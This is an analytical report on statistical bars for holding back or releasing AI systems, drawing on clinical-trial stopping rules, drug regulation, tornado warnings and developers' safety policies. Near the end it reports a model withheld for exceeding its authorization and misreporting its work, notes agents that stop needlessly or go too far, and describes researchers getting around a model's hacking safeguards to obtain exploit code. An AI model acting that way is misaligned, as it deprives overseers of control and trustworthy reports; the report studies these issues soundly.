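In a clinical trial, a committee often checks the results several times and can stop the trial early. McPherson found that with ten checks, a p-value threshold of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Pocock's boundary also uses the same threshold at every check, which is about 1.6% for five evenly spaced checks, according to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. Peto's rule sets the threshold at 0.1% for the first four checks and 5% for the last. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts extremely strict and relaxes to about 4% at the end, so a trial that runs to completion loses very little from the early checks.

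These boundaries assume that the committee has planned how many looks it will take. Slud and Wei introduced a more flexible approach, called error spending, in which the committee treats the permitted 5% as a budget and decides how much of it to use by each look. As *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, Lan and DeMets then made the spending depend on the share of the data collected, t. The committee can therefore move a look, as long as it doesn't choose the date because of the results. For a 5% budget, their two best-known formulas are:

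Pocock type: amount spent = 5% × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: amount spent = 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√t))

| Share of data collected | Spent, Pocock type | Spent, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

The choice between a Pocock and an O'Brien–Fleming plan can change the decision. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At the second look, a Pocock plan would have stopped the trial because the treatment seemed unlikely to show a benefit. An O'Brien–Fleming plan would have narrowly allowed it to continue, since the measure of benefit was 0.87 and the limit was 0.88. A committee that chose its boundary after seeing the data could have justified either decision.

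A committee can also use different boundaries for harm and benefit. *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* describes a trial of chloroquine and other drugs in which the planners used a Pocock boundary for harm and an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for benefit. After a quarter of the patients had enrolled, evidence of harm had to reach 2.37 standard deviations, and evidence of benefit 4.33. The planners accepted weaker early evidence of harm because they weren't trying to prove it definitively. A developer monitoring a new model could likewise require less evidence to restrict the model early than to remove its safeguards early.

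### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Error spending still requires a planned amount of data, and someone monitoring a released model may not have one. An e-process is a running e-value whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, no matter when monitoring stops. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that an e-process *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%.

The proof resembles the reasoning for a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game, can't borrow, and plans to stop on reaching $20. On average, the gambler can't end up with more than $1. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than 5%, those wins alone would push the average above $1.

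This solves the problem of retests in the running example. The developer takes "this system is dangerous" as the hypothesis, keeps a running product that is multiplied by 8 for each clean result and by 0.22 for each flag, and releases the system if the product reaches 100. Three clean results in a row give 512, which is enough. A system that fails its first test still needs three clean results afterwards, and one that fails its first two needs four. The developer can retest as often as it likes, but the flags stay in the product. If the results are independent, a dangerous system has at most a 1% chance of ever getting through, compared with 52% within seven tries before. Wald's test uses the same multiplication, with a second boundary for holding the system.

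Zhou and colleagues apply the method to audits in which the auditor chooses each new case after seeing the previous results. They test two hypotheses together: that the AI system performs well enough on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total, and that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a group on which it does not. The auditor in effect bets on where the system will fail, and the winnings form an e-process.

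They ran 100 simulations for each method, using GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and a system they had made worse at chemistry. After each new answer, the adaptive auditor retrained a model to predict failures and then sampled from the group that looked weakest. It found the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed plan. An auditor who already knew the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 answers. When they simulated a system with no weakness, no method falsely reported one.

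They then audited a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The data covered 81 notes and 28 categories, for 2,268 comparisons with human annotations. The pipeline agreed with the humans 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst category. The adaptive auditor had no access to the categories but still learned to concentrate on the worst ones.

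Zhou and colleagues also prove that an audit of this kind can fail a system early but cannot usefully pass one early. An auditor who adapts might find a weakness in the next case, so a procedure that limits wrongful passes to 5% can pass a sound system at most 5% of the time before the agreed budget of cases runs out. This is a statistical argument for a minimum amount of testing. The result also depends on the auditor. The fixed-plan auditors often passed systems that had the weakness, and those passes were correct only in the sense that these auditors were not going to find it.

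These experiments measured accuracy rather than dangerous abilities, and such tests have had few other applications so far. Velasevic and colleagues use similar tests to design contracts that protect customers from an AI company that secretly switches them to a worse model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) says that nobody had yet applied such methods to judging whether the evidence used in governance is sufficient. It also mentions a version that reacts only to changes that make performance worse, so developers would not get a false alarm every time their users changed.

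### Applicants who know more than the regulator

All of these guarantees limit how often a submitted bad system passes, but not how many bad systems people submit, which depends on what applicants stand to gain.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from drug approval. Suppose a trial costs $10 million, and a regulator approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless will lose $5 million on average by running a trial, so it won't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company will gain $40 million on average. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless, even though the test is the same.

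The remedy is to tie the bar to the payoff. Submitting a product known to be bad doesn't pay if:

chance of wrongful approval ≤ cost of applying / value of approval

For the billion-dollar drug, this gives a limit of 1%. Bates and colleagues apply the rule to simplified versions of the procedures used by the US Food and Drug Administration, assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total:

| Requirement | Chance that a placebo passes | Average profit if approval is worth $10 billion | Average profit if approval is worth $100 billion |
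|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | about zero | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

Testing an AI system can cost very little compared with the value of releasing it. If a round of tests costs $1 million and a release is worth $1 billion, the limit on the miss rate is 0.1%, a hundredth of the rate in the running example. This limit depends on the developer's profit and not on the harm, so a regulator would need to calculate a second limit based on the harm and use the stricter of the two.

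Bates and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits, reputational damage and sceptical insurers also discourage bluffing, and that companies rarely know for certain whether their drug works. They still worry because companies have a nearly endless supply of abandoned drug candidates to try. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer may be the many versions of a model saved during training. A developer could test them all and submit whichever one happened to pass.

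Later papers model applicants more realistically. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator minimises any weighted combination of the two errors, knowing that applicants will respond to the bar it sets. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) calculates limits on the share of approvals that are wrong when applicants dislike risk. A regulator who doesn't know what applicants privately believe can learn something from whether they apply, but only if those with weak products would lose on average by applying.

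Bates and colleagues also propose replacing the pass or fail verdict with a licence to earn a limited profit, equal to the cost of the test multiplied by an e-value for the hypothesis that the product is bad. An applicant with a bad product would then earn no more on average than it paid for the test. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to evidence that arrives in stages, when the applicant can stop whenever it likes. The regulator sets milestones, and the payments have to satisfy:

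sum of (payment / evidence level at which it is due) ≤ cost of entry

Suppose an AI developer pays $10 million to enter. The regulator could let the developer earn $50 million when the evidence of safety reaches 10, and another $500 million when it reaches 100. A dangerous system has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching the first milestone and a 1% chance of reaching the second. Its developer would therefore earn at most $5 million on average from each milestone, and the $10 million total would only cover the cost of entry. Earnings depend on the highest level the evidence has reached, because the developer keeps what it has earned even if later results are worse.

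The scheme makes bluffing unprofitable, but it doesn't limit the harm. A developer who sincerely believes a dangerous system is safe will still enter, and the system could do enormous damage before the developer has earned its first $50 million.

### From small-scale use to the next step

Staged release uses a similar idea to limit harm. The developer starts with a few users and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how fast a release can safely expand, using self-driving vehicles as their example.

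One method starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous fault at all. It assumes nothing about how often a faulty system would fail, and calculates the worst case. Suppose people are initially 92% confident that there is no fault. After any period of harmless use, they can be 95% confident that five times as much further use will also be harmless. In the worst case, the fault is rare enough to have had about a 70% chance of staying hidden so far, but common enough to have about an 84% chance of appearing during that further use.

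When the number of vehicles is growing, five times as much use takes less than five times as long. With a constant rate of production, total use grows with the square of time, so a year of harmless use gives confidence for only about another 1.45 years. In one example, five years of harmless use gives confidence for another 7.2 years, but only 4.5 if production then increases fourfold.

AI developers can expand far more quickly than carmakers. Suppose 10,000 people use a model for three months, or 30,000 user-months, without harm. With the same starting confidence, this supports another 150,000 user-months of use. That would last 100,000 users six weeks, but 100 million users only about an hour.

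Safe use is much stronger evidence against faults that often cause harm than against faults that rarely do. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, while the other 10% have one on about one flight in 100. The risk of an accident on a new model's first flight is then about one in 1,000. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk would fall to about one in seven million, because a bad model would almost certainly have had an accident by then. But if the bad models had an accident on one flight in 100,000, 1,000 safe flights would reduce the risk by only about 1%.

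Delayed harm is even harder to detect, because a three-month trial can end without incident while someone is working on an attack that takes six months to prepare. A trial with vetted users is also weak evidence about misuse by the public. Bishop and colleagues require future use to resemble past use, and warn, for example, against using a summer trial to predict winter driving.

Evidence from one setting can help a little in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 successful scenarios from an earlier setting raises confidence in its safety from 84% to about 90%. More driving in the old setting would raise it little further, because the limit depends on what people assumed beforehand.

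The method also assumes that the system doesn't change. Bishop and colleagues think it suits vehicles in mines and factories better than cars on public roads, which get frequent upgrades. AI models are also upgraded often. A developer could carry the evidence over to an upgraded model by showing that the upgrade made nothing worse, but the model's greater capability may itself make it more dangerous. A single mishap also destroys all the confidence the method has built up.

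Publishing a model's weights ends the sequence of tests and releases, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The developer therefore needs to be confident in all future use at once, which is where evidence from past use helps least. Bishop and colleagues find that people who want 95% confidence in 100 times as much use as they have already seen need to have been almost 95% confident before the trial began.

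## What do other fields show about false alarms and misses?

Nobody has a long record of deciding whether to hold or release AI systems, but drug regulators, environmental agencies and weather forecasters have made comparable decisions for decades. Psychologists have also studied how well people search for things they rarely find.

### Drug approval

To get a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a company has to show that it works, using a statistical test that an ineffective drug would usually have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Approving an ineffective drug corresponds to a miss and rejecting an effective one to a false alarm, so this convention limits misses.

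Drug trials cap the chance of approving an ineffective drug, conventionally at 2.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which cap would do patients the least expected harm for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. For pancreatic cancer it is between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional level. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it is between 1.2% and 1.5%.

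Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the same work, rate the severity of each disease from 0 to 1, based on deaths and disability among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71. They use the side effects of medical treatment, which score 0.07, to represent the harm a useless drug does. For pancreatic cancer, a wrongful approval is therefore about a tenth as bad as a wrongful rejection, so L is about 0.1. They then choose the trial size and the cut-off together. A larger trial is better at telling good drugs from useless ones, but it exposes more patients to a useless drug or delays a good one.

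| Disease | L | Patients in each half of the trial | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.1 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.14 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Leukaemia | 0.33 | 1,724 | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.4 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The best cap is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases.

These figures assume that half of the drugs tested in trials work. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best cap would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. If only 10% worked, the same formulas would give a cap of about 4%, close to the convention. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) warns that a loose cap could also lower the share of tested drugs that work, because it would encourage companies to test unpromising ones.

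Some critics say the FDA is too strict because it worries more about deaths the public can see than deaths it can't. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that newspapers can write about identifiable people who died when the agency approved a bad drug, while those who die because it failed to approve a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard".

The 20 diseases with a best cap above 2.5% fit this claim, as does the FDA's practice of asking for two successful trials instead of one. Montazerhodjat and Lo add that the FDA's public meetings showed that patients and the agency see the risks differently.

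But the 2.5% convention is weak evidence of fear. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that it came to drug trials from other industries, mainly manufacturing, and that it is too lax for five of the diseases, including diabetes and breast cancer. The FDA also has four programmes that speed up the review of drugs for serious conditions, although no looser statistical limit appears in their published descriptions.

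Like the 5% convention in science, the cap implies different weights for the two errors depending on the prior. For a trial that detects 90% of effective drugs, the cap implies that a wrongful approval is about three times as bad as a wrongful rejection if half of all tested drugs work, but only about a third as bad if one in ten does.

The FDA may be becoming more flexible about false alarms. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that the FDA's draft guidance would let some companies, if the agency agrees, use trial designs that are not tied to a fixed false alarm (type I error) rate.

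These calculations take their costs from national statistics on death and disability, and AI developers have nothing comparable. A useless drug also harms mainly the people who take it, which helps keep L between about 0.1 and 2 for all 25 diseases. A dangerous AI system can harm people who have never used it, so its L could be far higher. The case against using one cap for every danger still applies to AI.

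### Claimed false alarms about health and the environment

Critics of precaution have published long lists of regulations they consider false alarms. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 such cases for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a European Environment Agency report, and accepted only four as false alarms.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk did not exist. The four that qualified, all from the United States, were the mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, official reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. They considered the evidence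 unsettled for another third. The rest included scares that never led to regulation and cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.

The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can still be a reasonable decision. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population and dedicated $135 million to producing the vaccine. About 40 million people received it, the programme caused some deaths, and the epidemic never came. But the 1968 pandemic had cost about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent a repeat, it was worth $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%. (This ignores the harm from the vaccine.)

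One member of the advisory committee also suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of this, though some experts say officials considered it during a break and decided distributing the vaccine would take too long.

In a commentary on Cambridge Network's website, the Scientific Alliance criticizes how Hansen and Tickner classified the cases. It calls their confidence ratings subjective and disagrees that the safety of genetically modified crops is unsettled. It also objects that their definition excludes scares that cause harm without leading to regulation. Its best example is the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, which led some parents not to vaccinate their children. The Alliance says the chapter treats this claim as an open question, but the chapter calls it an unregulated alarm and notes that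 health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The same definition would exclude a case in which a developer voluntarily held back a safe AI system.

The 88 cases are ones that somebody chose to complain about, and a few authors supplied most of them, so four out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are much rarer than misses, but the misses they refer to come from case studies that the agency's editors selected, so the two numbers are not comparable.

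If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 33. Proving that something is harmless can be very hard. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A definition that requires this kind of proof will make false alarms look rare even if they are common.

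### Tornado warnings and trust

False alarms can do further harm if people stop believing the next warning, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, compared with 81% of flags in the running example. Meteorologists call this share the false-alarm ratio, which is different from the false-alarm rate.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for other differences, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by detecting more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms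 if that meant detecting fewer tornadoes.

Their data show who was hurt but not how people responded to the warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents within a month of severe weather. In counties with higher false-alarm ratios, people were less likely to take shelter or protect themselves in other ways, but they didn't seem to know that their warnings were less reliable. Nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2 out of 10, and the actual ratio in their county did not reliably predict their answers. If people don't notice false alarms, it is hard to see how lost trust could explain the difference in behaviour. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

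Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. About 58% agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Many also reported relief and gratitude when the tornado didn't come. These answers may overstate how well people respond to warnings, because respondents were describing their own past behaviour or guessing what they would do.

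Most research on other hazards also finds little or no cry-wolf effect, according to Trainor and colleagues. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) adds the condition that people understand the basis for the warning. However, UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that when a hazard has many false alarms, people become less likely to act on warnings over time, though openness can help restore trust. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that LeClerc and Joslyn found people were more likely to trust and follow a warning that included a probability.

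A developer that says there is a 10% chance its system is dangerous might therefore lose less trust if the system proves safe than one that just calls it dangerous. But sheltering from a tornado takes little time, while holding back an AI system can take months and cost a lot of money. Customers and investors may be less forgiving of a false alarm than people who learn that a tornado has missed their house.

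### Searching for rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

In a 2007 study that Landy cites, Wolfe and colleagues found that the rarity of targets changes people's cut-off rather than their ability to tell targets from other objects. Several attempts to correct the cut-off failed. A short practice period with many targets and full feedback worked, and the volunteers then kept a better cut-off even when targets were rare.

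Someone who only wants to make as few errors as possible should demand stronger evidence when targets are rare. With the test in the running example, that person would miss about 14% of dangerous systems if half of all systems were dangerous, and 63% if only 5% were. This policy is wrong if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and the experiments suggest that telling reviewers this may not be enough.

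The volunteers judged long series of pictures quickly, while a committee reviewing an AI model has weeks and many kinds of evidence. The experiments are more relevant to staff who check the records of AI agents for signs of misbehaviour, because nearly all of those records will contain none. Their employer could mix in some records of known misbehaviour. This would make misbehaviour less rare among the records and show how often the staff miss it.

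### Errors that nobody sees

A warning doesn't stop a tornado or an earthquake, so forecasters can usually find out whether they were right. In October 2024, Israel's warning system mistook a planned military explosion for an earthquake and alerted more than a million people, as Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner describe in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*. No earthquake followed, so the alarm was clearly false.

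Holding back an AI system removes the evidence that would show whether it needed to be held back. Banks have the same problem with loans, since they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

In the running example, the developer releases 765 systems and holds 235. If all 5 misses come to light, the record will contain those 5 misses and none of the 190 false alarms. A developer that learned only from its recorded errors would lower the cut-off after each miss and never have a reason to raise it. Even a regulator with no fear of bad publicity could become too strict in this way.

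Correct holds are just as hard to see, so the bias can also work in the other direction. The same record could come from 1,000 systems of which 50 were dangerous and the test caught 45, or from 1,000 of which 10 were dangerous and it caught 5. In the first case 19% of the holds were justified, and in the second only 2% were. People can therefore cite the same record to argue that the holds prevented dozens of disasters or that nearly all of them were pointless.

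A developer can partly check whether its holds were justified by continuing to study the held systems. Thoroughly examining 30 of the 235, chosen at random, would reveal about six dangerous ones if 19% of the holds were justified, but probably none or one if only 2% were. No developer holds back hundreds of models, so this is more practical for request filters, where staff can review a sample of blocked requests. A filter's operator could also let through a small random share of the requests it would normally block and see what happens, but only where the possible harm is minor. However, further examination helps little if it has the same blind spots as the original test.

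If a developer holds back a system, a rival releases one with similar abilities and safeguards, and no harm follows, the hold is more likely to have been a false alarm. But a few months without harm are weak evidence if the harm would be rare or slow to appear.

Releasing the system to a limited group gives more direct evidence but carries some risk. Montazerhodjat and Lo mention similar proposals to approve drugs in stages instead of making a single yes-or-no decision.

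The developer can also estimate its false-alarm rate without releasing anything, by including negative controls (models it has good reason to think are safe) among the models its reviewers assess and not telling them which ones they are. The controls have to be about as capable as the models under review, because reviewers will easily clear an old, weak model, which would make the estimate too low.

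## What bars do AI developers apply?

AI developers almost never say how probable danger has to be before they hold a model back. Their safety policies instead set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one.

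### Thresholds and margins

Under these policies, if tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI, for example, has High and Critical thresholds in areas such as hacking and biology.

Most thresholds are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most of the twelve developers they assessed use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is an exception. A model reaches it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

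When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually still releases it, but with restrictions. A false alarm then leads to needless restrictions, which are a much smaller loss than a cancelled launch. This smaller loss raises L and so lowers the stopping probability. It therefore makes sense to restrict a model on weaker evidence than it would take to cancel it, provided the restrictions would prevent most of the harm.

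A developer can also leave a margin by setting the threshold below the ability it fears, in case the model improves between tests. A developer that tests less often needs a larger margin. Naver, a South Korean developer, commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, but seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for committing to a testing schedule.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's hacking filters also have a margin, meaning they are set to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger than ever before for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer harmful requests. It sends blocked requests to an older model, so a false alarm gives the user a weaker answer instead of none.

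The rules also differ in what the evidence must show. A developer can act once tests show that a model is dangerous, or act whenever tests can't rule danger out. This is the choice between "safe" and "dangerous" as the hypothesis to test, except that developers don't attach a number to "cannot rule out". Taken literally, the phrase would apply to every model, because no test can reduce the probability of danger to zero.

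### Starting from a tolerable risk

A developer with a capability threshold knows when to act, but still needs a reason to draw the line at that level of ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

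Under one proposal, a developer or regulator first sets a risk threshold and then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from an AI system's abilities to the harm. They use the model to work out what level of ability would push the risk over the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down.

Here is a fictional example. Suppose the limit is one extra biological attack per century, and that ten groups a year would try to use the system for one. The system may then add at most 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance of success, and that is the capability threshold. Above it, the developer needs safeguards:

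| Added chance of success per group | Extra attacks without safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | one per century | none |
| 0.5 points | one every 20 years | 80% |
| 2 points | one every 5 years | 95% |
| 10 points | one a year | 99% |

If 100 groups tried instead of ten, the threshold would fall to 0.01 points. Nobody knows the number of groups, which is why Koessler and colleagues don't want developers to follow risk estimates mechanically. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also worry that a hard limit on estimated risk would reward developers for producing low estimates. But they argue that setting a limit beforehand makes it harder for a developer to persuade itself that whatever risk it faces is acceptable.

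Whoever chooses the limit still has to weigh harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of safeguards should matter and how to treat uncertainty. The first two judgements also go into L, so a risk threshold has a cost ratio built into it even if nobody writes one down.

Developers have adopted the proposal's capability thresholds but not its risk thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites Koessler and colleagues and agrees that risk thresholds would be a more direct basis for decisions. It calls capability thresholds an effective compromise for now, because there is little historical data for estimating the risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in April 2026 developers were still mostly using capabilities as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

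Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers states the risk it will tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Some give a severity but not the probability they would accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No developer describes how it decides what risk to tolerate.

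Their study, from December 2025, scores each policy against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The scores measure what the policies promise, which may differ from what developers do. They also can't show whether a threshold is in the right place, because a developer gets credit for defining one clearly even if it is far too high. (Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which helped to write the policy of G42, the developer in third place.)

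### Six decisions

| Decision | Evidence | Action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that it crossed a weapons threshold | Released with stronger safeguards | Blocked harmless requests, extra security work |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive evidence of High ability in biology | Treated as High and released | Same |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High ability in hacking not established | Treated as High and released | Same |
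| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical ability in hacking not ruled out, then confirmed | Released with hacking abilities restricted | Less help for defenders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Fell short on staying within its authority and on reporting its work | Not released | Users wait for a better agent |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No specific incident | Training delayed by at least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals |

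All six decisions guard mainly against misses. In the first three, the developer acted before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make a biological or similar weapon. Under the ASL-3 standard, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, attackers with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.

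A false alarm in these cases would probably have done little harm. If abilities keep rising, the next model may well cross the threshold anyway. In that case, a precautionary rating only makes the developer do the required work sooner.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied the same rule at a higher level to GPT-6 Astra. It said it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was Critical, and paused internal work that did not meet its stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the rating. It then began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

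According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI promises in its policy to halt development at Critical thresholds. But they found that OpenAI doesn't define how much security is enough at each level, so outsiders have little way to judge whether OpenAI was right to continue development.

### An agent that gives up or goes too far

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model fell slightly short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

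Jain also described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding laziness when a task becomes difficult. An agent that meets an obstacle has to decide whether going around it would exceed its instructions. Stopping when the user would have been happy for it to continue is a false alarm, and continuing when it should have stopped is a miss. The agent can therefore make the same two kinds of error that OpenAI can make when deciding whether to release a model.

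GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, according to Jain. Training may have made it more likely to continue in every case, which would be a move along a single ROC curve. If so, training it to stop more often would bring the laziness back. A real improvement would be telling permitted steps from forbidden ones more accurately. OpenAI hasn't published the error rates that would show which happened.

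Academics who commented for Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision but not how OpenAI made it. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, called for independent oversight and noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it strange that anyone would debate whether to withhold it. He acknowledged that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. His comparison therefore assumes part of what the tests were supposed to establish, since the danger depends heavily on how often the brakes fail and at what speed.

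Anthropic's delay is the only one of the six decisions made without a model to test. Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, WPXI reported. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. He also said the delay would be longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

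The delay didn't seem to worry investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

### Was the suspension of Claude Fable 5 a false alarm?

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

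The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

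Many people argued that this was a false alarm. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. More than 100 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that it took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who says she is the only outside expert to have read the report, told Techzine that the researchers had not bypassed the safeguards and were doing ordinary defensive work.

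The best evidence for their view comes from negative controls. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. A result that safe models produce just as readily has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

This reasoning covers what the researchers obtained, but the government may have been more worried that they had got past the safeguards at all. The safeguards restricted a model that Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If someone could find a minor way around them so soon, a more serious one might follow. However, testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities. Most of the published evidence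 comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back.

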